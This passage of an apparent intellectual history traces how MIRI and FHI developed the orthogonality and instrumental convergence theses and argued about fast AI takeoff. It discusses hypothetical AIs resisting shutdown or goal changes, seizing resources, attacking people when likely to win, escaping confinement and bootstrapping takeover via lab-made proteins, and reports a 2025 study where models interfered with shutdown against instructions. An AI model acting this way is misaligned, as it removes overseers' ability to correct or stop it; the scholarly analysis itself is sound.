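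Muehlhauser did not explain how he arrived at his figure. If it meant 4,000 hours over the previous five years, the conversations would have averaged about 15 hours a week. That is a lot for two institutes with a handful of researchers each, but it is plausible if he counted each person's time separately, so that an hour's conversation among four people counted as four hours. He was answering a reader who thought strategy was undervalued and wondered why people on LessWrong discussed it so little, so he had reason to stress how much discussion took place out of public view. He had also joined the Singularity Institute's staff only in 2011, and must have known about the earlier years largely from colleagues.

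Even a figure much lower than 4,000 hours would exceed the time they spent together at conferences. The Ashmolean workshop, the closest thing to a joint working session on Bostrom's book, had six hours of scheduled discussion. Counted generously, as six hours for each of the 20 people in the room, that would be 120 hours. A tenth of 4,000 hours is 400, which is still more than three times as much.

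Muehlhauser expected much of the strategy work that both institutes had done over the previous five years to reach the public through Bostrom's book. That would give the ideas a wide readership but make it hard for people outside the conversations to tell which ideas had started in Berkeley.

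## What did Singularity Institute authors publish in academic books?

Most of the strategy work stayed private, but Singularity Institute authors published several of their main arguments in academic books. Only one of these books, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, came from FHI's circle. Bostrom edited it with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, and Oxford University Press published it in 2008. The press belongs to the university but is separate from FHI, so publication there does not by itself indicate a link with Bostrom's group. Bostrom also wrote a chapter with Yudkowsky for a handbook that Cambridge University Press published in 2014. *Singularity Hypotheses*, a Springer volume with no editors from Oxford, contained the most chapters by Singularity Institute authors.

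### Yudkowsky on misjudging risk

Yudkowsky wrote two chapters of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). One, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, reviews experiments on how people misjudge probabilities and applies the results to disasters that could end humanity.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran one of these experiments with a die that had four green faces and two red ones. Students chose one of three sequences of colours and won $25 if it came up on successive rolls within 20 rolls of the die. Of 125 students, 65 per cent chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it cannot be more likely to come up. It looks more likely because it has more green, and the die is mostly green.

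In the same way, an extra detail can make a forecast sound more plausible while making it less probable. Yudkowsky applied this to reassuring forecasts as well as alarming ones. If humanity's safety depends on five separate things all going right, a confident description of each may hide how easily one could fail.

Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa tested people's confidence in their own estimates. They asked people to estimate quantities, such as total egg production in the United States, by giving a range they were 98 per cent sure contained the answer. About 20 of 1,000 answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. In a second experiment, people's ranges missed the answer 34 per cent of the time at first, and still missed it 19 per cent of the time after they received feedback and a long explanation of the problem.

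Yudkowsky concluded that when an expert calls a disaster a million-to-one chance without data or a well-tested model, the odds are probably more like 20 to 1, though he admitted that this was not an exact conversion. He also called one of his own earlier forecasts "complete gibberish". It had given a 90 per cent chance that AI would be developed between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018.

People may underestimate the risk of extinction because they have never experienced it, but they may also overestimate a particular catastrophe because someone has described it vividly, so the experiments don't establish that existential risks are greater than people think. Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody had yet done experiments on how people think about existential risks specifically. He advised that a committee on a dangerous physics experiment, for example, should include someone who understood both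 the physics and the mistakes people make about extreme risks. This was an argument for making existential risk a field of study, as FHI was trying to do.

### Yudkowsky on the minds of machines

Yudkowsky's other chapter was *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He opened a draft of the chapter (Yudkowsky, 2006) by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it".

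They do so partly because they imagine a machine's mind as human. People predict one another by putting themselves in the other person's place, and Yudkowsky used a calculation about evolution to explain why this works. If a complex biological trait needs ten genes, and half of the population carries each gene independently of the others, only one individual in 1,024 will have all ten. Natural selection will then rarely have a chance to favour the complete trait. A species can therefore evolve complex machinery only in small steps, with each part becoming almost universal before others come to depend on it. As a result, humans share nearly all of their mental machinery, but an AI need not have any of it.

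Yudkowsky also warned against inferring what a machine will do from what it could do. A superintelligence might be able to make a cheesecake the size of a city, but it would need a reason to make one. This separation of ability from motive resembles what Bostrom later called the orthogonality thesis.

Yudkowsky wrote that even well-meaning programmers could fail, either philosophically or technically. In a philosophical failure, they choose the wrong goal. For example, a late nineteenth-century idealist might have programmed a powerful AI to bring about communism and regretted the result. In a technical failure, the programmers misunderstand their own program, so it does not do what they intended.

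Yudkowsky's example of a technical failure was Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to build machines that would learn to recognise happiness from human faces, voices and body language, and then value it. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence trained in this way might fill the world with molecular smiley faces. He compared the error with a well-known and possibly apocryphal story about a neural network that seemed to have learnt to find tanks in photographs, but had really learnt to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Hibbard read a draft and replied that the comparison did not apply to reinforcement learning in general, and that he had replaced the 2001 proposal with a better one in 2004. The Singularity Institute still awarded Hibbard its Turing Prize in 2012.

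The distinction helps sort mistakes, but it doesn't tell a programmer where to begin. Yudkowsky thought AI researchers would find the subject hard even to raise, because the field's past experiences had made it daring to discuss human-level AI at all. He wrote that talk of making a superhuman AI Friendly went two steps further. A book on global catastrophes may have been an easier place to publish, since its readers expected extreme possibilities.

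On 4 June 2006, Yudkowsky sent drafts of the two chapters to several mailing lists and asked readers to report any gross mistakes while he could still make changes (*Two draft papers*, 2006). Ćirković evidently commented too, because a footnote in the chapter on biases credits him with pointing out that a volcanic eruption about 75,000 years ago may have nearly wiped out humanity. The Singularity Institute later counted both chapters as peer-reviewed, but it is unknown whether anyone besides the editors refereed them.

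### Bostrom and Yudkowsky on ethics

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter in the *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, begins with a problem that could arise without superintelligence. In their hypothetical example, a bank uses a machine-learning program to assess mortgage applications. The bank hides applicants' race from the program, but the program still rejects black applicants more often, perhaps because it uses their addresses. If the program is a complicated neural network, the bank may never find out why. Bostrom and Yudkowsky therefore want programs that make such decisions to be open to inspection and predictable to the people they affect.

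An AI's behavior is harder to predict if it has general intelligence. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not have listed a move for every possible position. If they had chosen the moves themselves, the machine would have played no better than they did. They could predict only that its moves would tend to lead to a win. The makers of an AGI also could not foresee its actions, so they would have to verify what it was trying to achieve. Yudkowsky had already used the chess argument in his chapter on AI and global risk.

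The chapter then turns to what people might owe to machines. Bostrom and Yudkowsky consider two grounds for moral status, the standing of a being that matters for its own sake. One is sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pain. The other is sapience, which includes self-awareness and the ability to respond to reasons. They propose two principles:

- **Substrate non-discrimination:** two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and conscious experience and differ only in what they are made of.
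- **Ontogeny non-discrimination:** two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and conscious experience and differ only in how they came into existence.

They support the first principle by comparing a preference for carbon over silicon with a preference for one skin colour over another. For the second, they note that even opponents of human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would matter as much as any other. The people who create an artificial mind might still have special duties to it, as parents do to their children.

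Both principles apply only to beings with the same conscious experience, and there is no agreed way to establish that a machine's experience is the same as a human's. Neither principle implies that a computer could be conscious, so a sceptic could accept both and still deny moral status to every machine.

Artificial minds could also raise questions that these principles leave open. An emulation that ran 1,000 times faster than a human brain would experience a four-year prison sentence as 4,000 years. Bostrom and Yudkowsky formulate a principle that experienced time is what counts, but say that they do not argue for it. An emulation might also copy itself within minutes, and it would then be hard for a society both to let everyone reproduce freely and to support every child whose parents could not.

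Bostrom and Yudkowsky discuss superintelligence last. They suggest that if Archimedes had built a lasting AI with the moral code of ancient Greece, it might have gone on treating slavery as acceptable. They infer that people today, who may also be making moral mistakes they cannot see, should not simply give a superintelligence an improved version of their own morality. They do not offer a method that would let the machine do better.

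The handbook's editors, the philosophers Keith Frankish and William Ramsey, commented in detail on an earlier version, and Rebecca Roache of FHI helped with the research. The Singularity Institute also counted this chapter as peer-reviewed, but again there is no public record of the referees. The latest works in the chapter's bibliography date from 2009, so the authors had probably written most of it several years before it came out.

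### *Singularity Hypotheses*

In *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Moor and colleagues tried to turn talk of a singularity into claims that scientists could test. The four editors worked at universities in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, but none worked at Oxford. They put 15 questions to economists, computer scientists, philosophers and others, and published essays by believers and sceptics with short replies.

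According to MIRI, its staff wrote three of the chapters and a research associate, Joshua Fox, co-wrote a fourth. One of the three, Yudkowsky's "Friendly Artificial Intelligence", is only a shortened version of his 2008 chapter on AI. In another, Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm argued that human values are complex and hard to specify. The book is copyrighted 2012, but MIRI says it came out in 2013.

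In the remaining chapter, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow through an intelligence explosion. They also argued that such an explosion could destroy everything people value if nobody controlled it, but would bring enormous benefits if somebody did.

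"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, avoided telling a detailed story about the future, since a story with many steps is improbable even if each step is likely. It looked for outcomes that many different routes could produce, because people tend to underestimate how probable these are. Yudkowsky had made both points in his chapter on biases. The paper also used his definition of intelligence as the power to achieve goals across many domains, divided by the resources used. By this definition, a machine could be intelligent without being conscious.

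Their case for the first claim rested more on uncertainty than on a forecast. They argued that experts had a poor record of predicting AI, and that faster hardware would not produce it unless someone solved the software problem. More than 50 years of research without success made AI unlikely in the next year, but did not settle whether it would arrive in the next few decades. Whole brain emulation might be easier to predict, because it depended mostly on improving existing technologies. They relied on Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap for this point and took their definition of AI from a paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, so the book included Oxford research even though Oxford did not edit it.

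In support of the second claim, they answered an objection from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that an intelligence explosion would follow if researchers created AI by a method they could easily keep improving. McDermott replied that no such method exists unless P equals NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Muehlhauser and Salamon agreed that P probably does not equal NP, but thought McDermott's definition of such a method was too strict, because it required each improved program to solve larger and larger problems of a notoriously hard kind within a reasonable time. A machine could fail that test and still improve until it vastly outperformed humans.

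The third claim is that a machine far better than people at science, manufacturing and persuasion would not need to bargain with them. Unless its makers had programmed it to preserve what people value, it might destroy those things, and people too, as a side effect. Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted researchers to find out how to give an AI stable and desirable goals before making AI much more capable.

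Robin Hanson wrote the printed reply, which was unsympathetic despite his affiliation with FHI. He argued that the worry had little to do with AI. In his view, human power has grown faster and faster over history, and values have changed faster when power has. Older people therefore share the world with more capable younger generations who want different things. Hanson quoted the passage about bargaining with the machines, replacing them with "descendants", to show that it described an ancient conflict between generations. He called people who would hold back progress until they could control their descendants' values "value totalitarians", comparing them to totalitarian rulers who sacrifice economic growth to keep political control.

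Hanson's comparison works best for emulations, which would start out with human minds, and he noted that Muehlhauser and Salamon seemed wary even of those. It is weaker for AI built from scratch. If Yudkowsky's argument about the ten genes is right, grandchildren inherit nearly all of their grandparents' mental machinery, so even a rebellious generation will share many of their concerns. A machine of a new design would share only the concerns its makers managed to give it. Hanson had a stronger argument that caution has a downside, because slowing AI down would also delay the benefits of more capable machines.

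Muehlhauser publicly asked for comments on the chapter well before it was printed. In December 2011, under the username lukeprog, he posted part of the text on LessWrong as *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*. One reader complained that the first sentence, a claim that humans may create human-level AI this century, "says so little". The printed chapter opens with almost the same sentence. Early in 2012, Muehlhauser announced in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'* that the complete draft was under peer review and again invited comments.

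MIRI calls the whole book peer-reviewed. In their introduction, Eden and colleagues explain how they invited the essays but don't mention referees. Muehlhauser's announcement is therefore the better evidence, because he made it while the review was apparently under way.

### Vincent Müller's collection

While at FHI, Vincent Müller edited the papers from the December 2012 conference on the risks of AGI, including the two institutes' joint study of AI predictions, but they appeared as a journal volume rather than a book. FHI selected the conference papers by double-blind review, in which neither authors nor reviewers know each other's names. The refereeing of the book chapters is less well documented.

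## How did arguments about an AI's goals pass between Berkeley and Oxford?

Two claims about goals underlie most of what the two institutes wrote on the dangers of AI. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. The second, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. If both are true, a very intelligent machine might be indifferent to people and still harm them because they were in the way of an unrelated goal. Bostrom stated the two theses under these names in 2012, but Yudkowsky had set out much of the reasoning in 2001, in his work for the Singularity Institute.

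### Early versions, 2001–2003

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) argued that people wrongly expect an AI to be selfish. Humans put themselves at the centre of their goals because natural selection acted mainly on individuals. Nothing similar would shape a machine's goals unless its programmers added it, so an unselfish AI would not be suppressing selfish impulses. This is part of the orthogonality thesis, though Yudkowsky was discussing selfishness rather than goals in general.

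He came closer to instrumental convergence when he wrote that some subgoals are "convergent" because they serve many different "supergoals", his term for final goals. An AI has reason to want the future to contain a capable agent that shares its goals. The simplest way to ensure this is to survive and become more capable itself, but a visitor from another star with identical goals would also meet this aim.

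Yudkowsky also saw exceptions. An AI that could finish its task once and for all would have no reason to keep existing afterwards, and an AI whose goal was to terminate itself would not try to survive.

His example of what could go wrong was an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. It turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and kills everyone in the process. Converting the last few planets might add very little to its chances of success, but the AI would still do it if its goals gave no weight to what was already there.

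Yudkowsky did not think this was a "killer problem" for Friendly AI, because an AI that understood why people wanted the proof would not kill them to get it. An AI would do so only if its programmers had made the proof itself its final goal, which he thought would take "sheer gibbering stupidity".

Bostrom took up the subject in 2003, when he was at Oxford but had not yet founded FHI. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. It would turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Unlike Yudkowsky, he thought a well-meaning team could cause such a disaster by making a serious design mistake.

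Bostrom cited *Creating Friendly AI* when he wrote that a superintelligence's top goal should be friendliness. He also cited Yudkowsky's web page on the AI-box experiments as preliminary evidence that a confined AI could talk its way out. The Singularity Institute's ideas had therefore reached Oxford in print two years before FHI opened. Bostrom gave no source for the paperclip example, and the citations don't show whether he had Yudkowsky's pages on convergent subgoals in mind.

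The 2003 paper also explains why an AI would resist a change to its goals. Suppose its top goal is X and it considers changing that goal to Y. It has to judge the change by its current goal, and a future self that wanted Y would do less to bring about X, so it will normally reject the change.

Bostrom welcomed an AI's tendency to preserve its goals, because an AI that started out friendly would not deliberately stop being friendly. Yudkowsky had listed goal preservation among the convergent subgoals that designers should avoid, because it would prevent an AI from correcting its makers' moral mistakes. The tendency protects bad goals as well as good ones, so whether it is welcome depends on how confident the programmers can be that they chose well. In 2003 Bostrom was hopeful enough to favour building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", partly because it could help people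 survive other dangers such as nanotechnology.

### Omohundro's drives and Shulman's reply

Steve Omohundro, who gave a keynote at FHI's 2012 conference, turned instrumental convergence into a fuller argument. The Singularity Institute interviewed him about self-improving AI in October 2007, according to his website, Self-Aware Systems (2009). In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that a harmless goal is not enough to make an AI harmless. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

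Omohundro's main example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), a transcript of a ten-minute presentation he gave in Memphis in March 2008, applies the example to each drive. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it has reason to prevent this. Better software would improve all its later games, so it has reason to rewrite itself. If somebody changed its goal, it would stop pursuing chess, so it has reason to protect the goal. More matter, energy and computing time would help it play, so it has reason to acquire them, and its goal gives it no reason to consider who else needs them.

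Omohundro added an argument from economics. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could go round in circles forever, spending money on each trip without ending up better off. An AI able to inspect its own design would look for weaknesses like this and remove those that were easy enough to fix. It would increasingly behave like the rational agent of economic theory, which assigns a number, or utility, to each outcome and chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

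Omohundro thanked Carl Shulman for comments that led to additions to the paper, though there is no evidence that Shulman was working for the Singularity Institute that early. Omohundro credited him with an exception to the rule that an AI will protect its goals. In a conflict, an agent might gain by giving itself a desire for revenge, even revenge that would harm the agent itself, and letting its opponent see the change. The opponent would then know the threat was real and might not attack.

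Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, asked when these drives would lead an AI to attack people. An AI that wants more resources may still do better by cooperating if it could lose a fight. Let *W* be the value it places on winning, *L* on losing and *C* on cooperating, and let *p* be its chance of winning. It has reason to attack only if:

*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* > *C*

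Suppose that winning a conflict is worth 100 to the AI, losing 0 and cooperation 60. The AI then does better by fighting than by cooperating only if its chance of winning is above 60 per cent. If people can easily satisfy its demands, so that cooperation is worth 95, that threshold rises to 95 per cent.

Shulman suggested that if nobody could make reliably safe AIs, people might still reduce the danger by building ones whose demands took few resources to satisfy. People could also credibly commit to making cooperation nearly as attractive to an AI as victory. Neither measure does much against an AI that is almost certain to win and still wants more than people would give it.

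### What Bostrom added in 2012

Bostrom (2012) brought the two claims together in *The Superintelligent Will*, published in the philosophy journal *Minds and Machines*. His orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go with "more or less any final goal".

The argument for the thesis depends on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. An agent can use this skill to pursue any goal. A planner that is good at finding ways to cure a disease need not plan any worse when its goal is to count the grains of sand on a beach.

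Bostrom allowed some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about which agents are possible, so it doesn't imply that every goal is equally easy to program. Bostrom thought a simple goal like calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to program than concern for human welfare.

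Much of the paper answers philosophers who might expect a very intelligent agent to become good. David Hume held that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire. If he was right, an AI could learn every moral truth and remain unmoved. Bostrom wanted the thesis to survive even if Hume was wrong, and described three ways in which it could:

- The AI might have other desires strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs motivated it to do.
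- High intelligence might not require an agent to acquire the beliefs that motivate by themselves.
- The AI might be so unlike a human that it had nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires.

Bostrom treated moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, in a similar way. He allowed that anyone who fully understood those facts might act on them, but argued that an AI could be an excellent planner and lack whatever faculty such understanding requires. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom replied that the man could still be very good at getting what he wanted, and that this ability matters for predicting what a powerful machine would do.

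According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, attaining certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for many different goals and in many different circumstances. He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five: self-preservation, keeping the same final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

Bostrom called Omohundro's papers "pioneering" and said their underlying idea was the same as his own, but he disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that an agent struggles to resist. He pointed out that people rarely have a drive to fill in their tax returns, though doing so serves many of their goals. He was also more cautious than Omohundro about whether an agent would try to become more rational. An agent with inconsistent beliefs could lose money to a clever bookmaker, but an agent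 that never expects to meet one may have no reason to spend effort on making its beliefs consistent.

The clearest evidence of borrowing is in Bostrom's list of situations where an agent might change its own goals. Omohundro had given three such cases in his Memphis talk: a goal that refers to itself, a goal that takes up too much storage, and Shulman's case of a commitment that others can see. Bostrom listed all three in more general terms and added a fourth, in which others have preferences about what the agent's goals should be. For the case of visible commitments, he cited Shulman's 2010 Singularity Institute manuscript. Shulman's point had therefore reached an Oxford philosopher's journal article through Omohundro's talk and that manuscript.

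### An AI that wants 32 paperclips

Bostrom argued in a footnote that limiting a trivial goal might not make it safe, because even an AI whose goal is to make only 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources without end.

Suppose the AI gives an outcome a value of 1 if it has made 32 good paperclips and 0 otherwise. It finishes the job and is 99 per cent sure that every clip meets the specification. A careful inspection would remove nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, raising its confidence to 99.9 per cent and the expected value from 0.99 to 0.999. Another inspection would raise the expected value to 0.9999. Each gain is a tenth of the one before, but it is never zero. If inspection carries no penalty and the AI has nothing better to do, it will keep inspecting and looking for materials to build better instruments.

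The same reasoning leads to the other convergent goals. The AI can't inspect the clips if somebody switches it off, and it won't if somebody changes its goal. People who might interfere therefore threaten the last fraction of a per cent.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that inspections don't reduce the value of the outcome. If each inspection reduced it by 0.001, the AI would carry out the first, which gains 0.009, and refuse the second, which gains 0.0009. A designer could try to build in such a penalty, but it would have to cover every kind of action the AI might take. Bostrom's example shows that a small target does not by itself limit the resources an AI will use, but it leaves open whether someone could design an AI that stops.

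### Armstrong's defence and the joint article

Stuart Armstrong defended the orthogonality thesis at greater length in "General Purpose Intelligence: Arguing the Orthogonality Thesis" (2013). He was writing for philosophers who assume that a sufficiently clever AI would work out the right morality and follow it. He conceded that the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence and others would be too complicated to use. He argued instead for the narrower claim that very intelligent agents could exist with almost any other goal.

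Armstrong began with idealised agents that have unlimited computing power. The mathematical description of such an agent works with any utility function, and replacing the function doesn't change the agent's abilities. For human-level AI, he pointed to the variety of human motives. If programmers could copy human minds, they could at least build an AI with any goal that some person has had, then push its goals further by rewarding more extreme behaviour.

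His most interesting argument starts with an "oracle", a superintelligent AI that only answers questions, and answers them accurately. Someone could connect it to a human-level AI with any goal. The human-level AI would ask the oracle about the consequences of each possible action, then take the one that best served its goal. The combined system would be superintelligent and have that goal. Anyone who rejects the thesis for superintelligence must therefore explain why nobody could build the oracle, or why it would stop giving accurate answers to agents with bad goals.

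Armstrong also drew on the contacts between the two institutes for this argument. He posted a draft for comment, and thanked Yudkowsky and members of LessWrong as well as Bostrom, Anders Sandberg and Daniel Dewey at FHI.

The theses returned to Berkeley in *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom 2014), a short article for *Think*, a philosophy journal for general readers. Muehlhauser and Bostrom took the argument for orthogonality almost word for word from Bostrom's 2012 paper. Their example of instrumental convergence was an AI trying to solve the Riemann hypothesis, which Yudkowsky had used in 2001, and they quoted his later remark that people are "made of atoms" an AI could use for something else. MIRI counted the article among its own publications for 2013, when it first appeared online.

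The article also replied to Robin Hanson, who had compared the conflict between humans and machines to one between generations. Muehlhauser and Bostrom argued that even people willing to give way to their "descendants" would have to work hard to make those descendants worthwhile, because humanity's heirs might otherwise be a mass of computers calculating the digits of pi.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom's shorter version for general readers left out some of Bostrom's earlier caution. In 2012 he had written that an agent might not find it worthwhile to gather more resources if it faced equally powerful competitors or lacked cheap technology. He and Muehlhauser wrote that a superintelligence with almost any final goal would want the resources people depend on. This claim is easier to support if the machine has no serious rivals, and they made that plausible by arguing that AI might improve very quickly.

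### Did FHI "formalize" an existing discussion?

Sandberg wrote in his history that FHI "formalized many discussions in the nascent AI safety community", and gave the two theses as examples. His footnote cites only Bostrom's 2012 paper and Armstrong's 2013 paper. But in his own notes, Bostrom cited Omohundro, Shulman, Yudkowsky and Peter de Blanc, whose Singularity Institute paper discussed how an AI's goals might survive a change in its picture of the world. He also thanked Muehlhauser for comments.

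Sandberg's description is fair for orthogonality, if "formalized" means naming, defining and defending an idea. Yudkowsky had separated intelligence from human motives, but Bostrom made this a general claim and showed how it could be compatible with several theories of ethics. Neither Bostrom nor Armstrong gave a mathematical proof.

FHI contributed less to instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky had the idea, the word "convergent" and several of the exceptions by 2001, and Omohundro had most of the list of convergent goals by 2008. Bostrom made the claim more precise and qualified it better. "The Superintelligent Will" cites neither *Creating Friendly AI* nor Bostrom's 2003 paper, so a reader following its references would date the idea to Omohundro in 2008, seven years too late.

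Citations can't settle who thought of each point first, because the two institutes discussed so much in private. The ideas could have travelled in either direction.

### The main objections

Vincent Müller, who had organised FHI's conferences on AI, later challenged how the two institutes used the word "intelligence". In "Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?" (2022), Müller and Michael Cannon argued that the case for danger uses the word in two senses. In their view, a machine can outwit humanity only if it has general intelligence, which in humans includes the ability to think about whether a goal is worth having. The orthogonality thesis, however, is about skill at choosing the means to a goal. An AI with only that skill might not be able to outwit humanity, and one with general intelligence might reconsider a goal such as making paperclips.

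One reply, based on Bostrom's framework, is that an AI could understand every argument against making paperclips and still have no reason to act on them, because it would judge a proposed change of goal by how many paperclips would result. This is convincing for an AI with a fixed and explicit final goal, but less so for one whose goals are vague or in conflict, as human goals often are. Bostrom himself had said in 2003 that people may not have a top goal, and that his argument about preserving goals need not apply to them.

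Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler disputed that argument in "A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence" (2025). They argued that an agent can abandon a goal without being instrumentally irrational. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has, and an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it.

They may be right about what rationality requires, but predicting behavior requires only a weaker claim. A paperclip-maker that plans ahead will expect more paperclips if it goes on wanting them than if its goal changes, so it will avoid the change if it chooses actions by their expected results. The objection has more force against the claim that *every* rational agent must protect its goals, since that includes agents that do not plan in this way.

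It is also unclear how much instrumental convergence can predict. In "Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?" (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney found some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But it is often impossible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. He thought the claim was more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. This fits Shulman's inequality, in which an AI's chance of winning can matter as much as its desire for resources.

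People are a counterexample to the thesis, since most of them do not try to acquire everything they can. Bostrom answered that people have limited technology and many competitors, so gaining more resources is often not worth it for them. A superintelligence without rivals could send out one self-copying spacecraft and eventually gain whole galaxies. This defends the thesis for an extreme case, but it also means the thesis predicts less about weaker machines.

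In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled that audience members at some of his early lectures had stood up, red in the face, to object that a chess robot would not protect itself. He thought the argument that it would was simple enough for his nine-year-old nephew to explain.

### Evidence from recent AI models

Researchers can now look for such behavior in real systems. In "Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models" (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, gave several leading models simple tasks and told them that a shutdown might interrupt the work. Some models sometimes interfered with the shutdown to finish their tasks, even when instructed to allow it.

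Omohundro had predicted this kind of behavior, and the models showed it without anyone giving them survival as a goal. But the results changed with the wording of the instructions, including how clearly they told the model to allow the shutdown and whether they mentioned self-preservation. A model might resist because it has reasoned that a stopped system can't complete its task. It might also be giving too much weight to an instruction to finish, or imitating the many stories about self-protective machines in its training data. The experiment shows that a model can resist shutdown, but not that it has a stable final goal or would seek unlimited resources.

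Such tests provide even less evidence about the orthogonality thesis, which concerns every possible combination of intelligence and goals. Today's leading models are a small and unrepresentative sample of possible minds, because developers train them on similar human writing and then train them to be helpful. If a capable model behaved badly, that would count against the idea that intelligence guarantees good conduct, but good behavior would not refute the thesis, since Bostrom never denied that people could build a superintelligence that valued human welfare.

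## How fast did each side think a machine could improve itself?

Carl Shulman argued that whether an AI attacks people depends on its chance of winning, which depends largely on how quickly it overtakes them. If machines improve over decades, people can correct their mistakes. If one machine overtakes everybody else in a few weeks, its makers may get only one attempt at choosing its goals. Yudkowsky thought the second case was likely. Robin Hanson thought it was unlikely, and the two argued about it on Overcoming Bias in late 2008.

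### The 2008 debate

MIRI published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, in 2013. "Foom" was slang for a very sudden rise in an AI's abilities.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools for making better tools. It keeps its improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

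The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would speed up their own improvement. Engelbart's team built a working hypertext system and in 1968 gave the first public demonstration of the mouse. But the tools do not seem to have made the team much more productive, even at improving the tools, and the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a small team of AIs would escape this limit.

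Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the leading competitor gets ahead. The gap tends to be large if quality depends on a few crucial design choices or if winning once makes it easier to win again, and small if firms buy from one another, share standards or leak information. He thought that farming and industry had produced less lopsided results than the origin of life because information leaked much more easily by then.

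Yudkowsky agreed with every item on the list but wanted to add "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. An AI that redesigns itself improves the designer, whereas Engelbart's mouse made engineers more productive without changing their brains.

Yudkowsky later described a typical case in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). An AI project starts a run of self-improvements that does not level off. The AI makes its early gains by writing better software for computers it already has, or can rent or steal, so it does not have to wait for new chip factories. Once it can predict how proteins fold, it emails DNA sequences to laboratories, uses the proteins they make to build molecular machinery, and soon has better technology than the rest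 of the world. The early climb might last months or years, or only days or seconds. (AlphaFold, a specialised program from DeepMind, largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020 without any such consequences, so this ability turned out to be a poor sign of general power.)

Hanson also expected fast change. In a post that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson counted four past jumps to faster growth: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He thought another jump might already be overdue. It would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to a month, compared with roughly every 15 years today. An economy that doubled every month would be 4,096 times as large after a year. He thought the most likely cause was whole brain emulation, because anyone who could afford more computers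 could immediately add skilled workers.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about speed than about who would benefit from it. Hanson expected an economy of trading firms to speed up together, while Yudkowsky expected one system to advance far faster than the rest of the economy.

### Past trends or underlying causes?

Hanson relied on what psychologists call the outside view. People predict the date they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine this year's shopping in detail. Hanson wanted to forecast machine intelligence the same way, by comparing it with earlier economic transitions. He warned that it is "way too easy" to invent new theories and abstractions, and said people should test them on familiar cases before applying them to the distant future.

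Yudkowsky answered with an idea from the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed that unemployment fell when inflation rose. When the US Federal Reserve tried to exploit this by accepting more inflation, employers and workers changed their expectations and the relationship shifted. Lucas concluded that economists should model the causes behind a trend to predict what will happen when those causes change.

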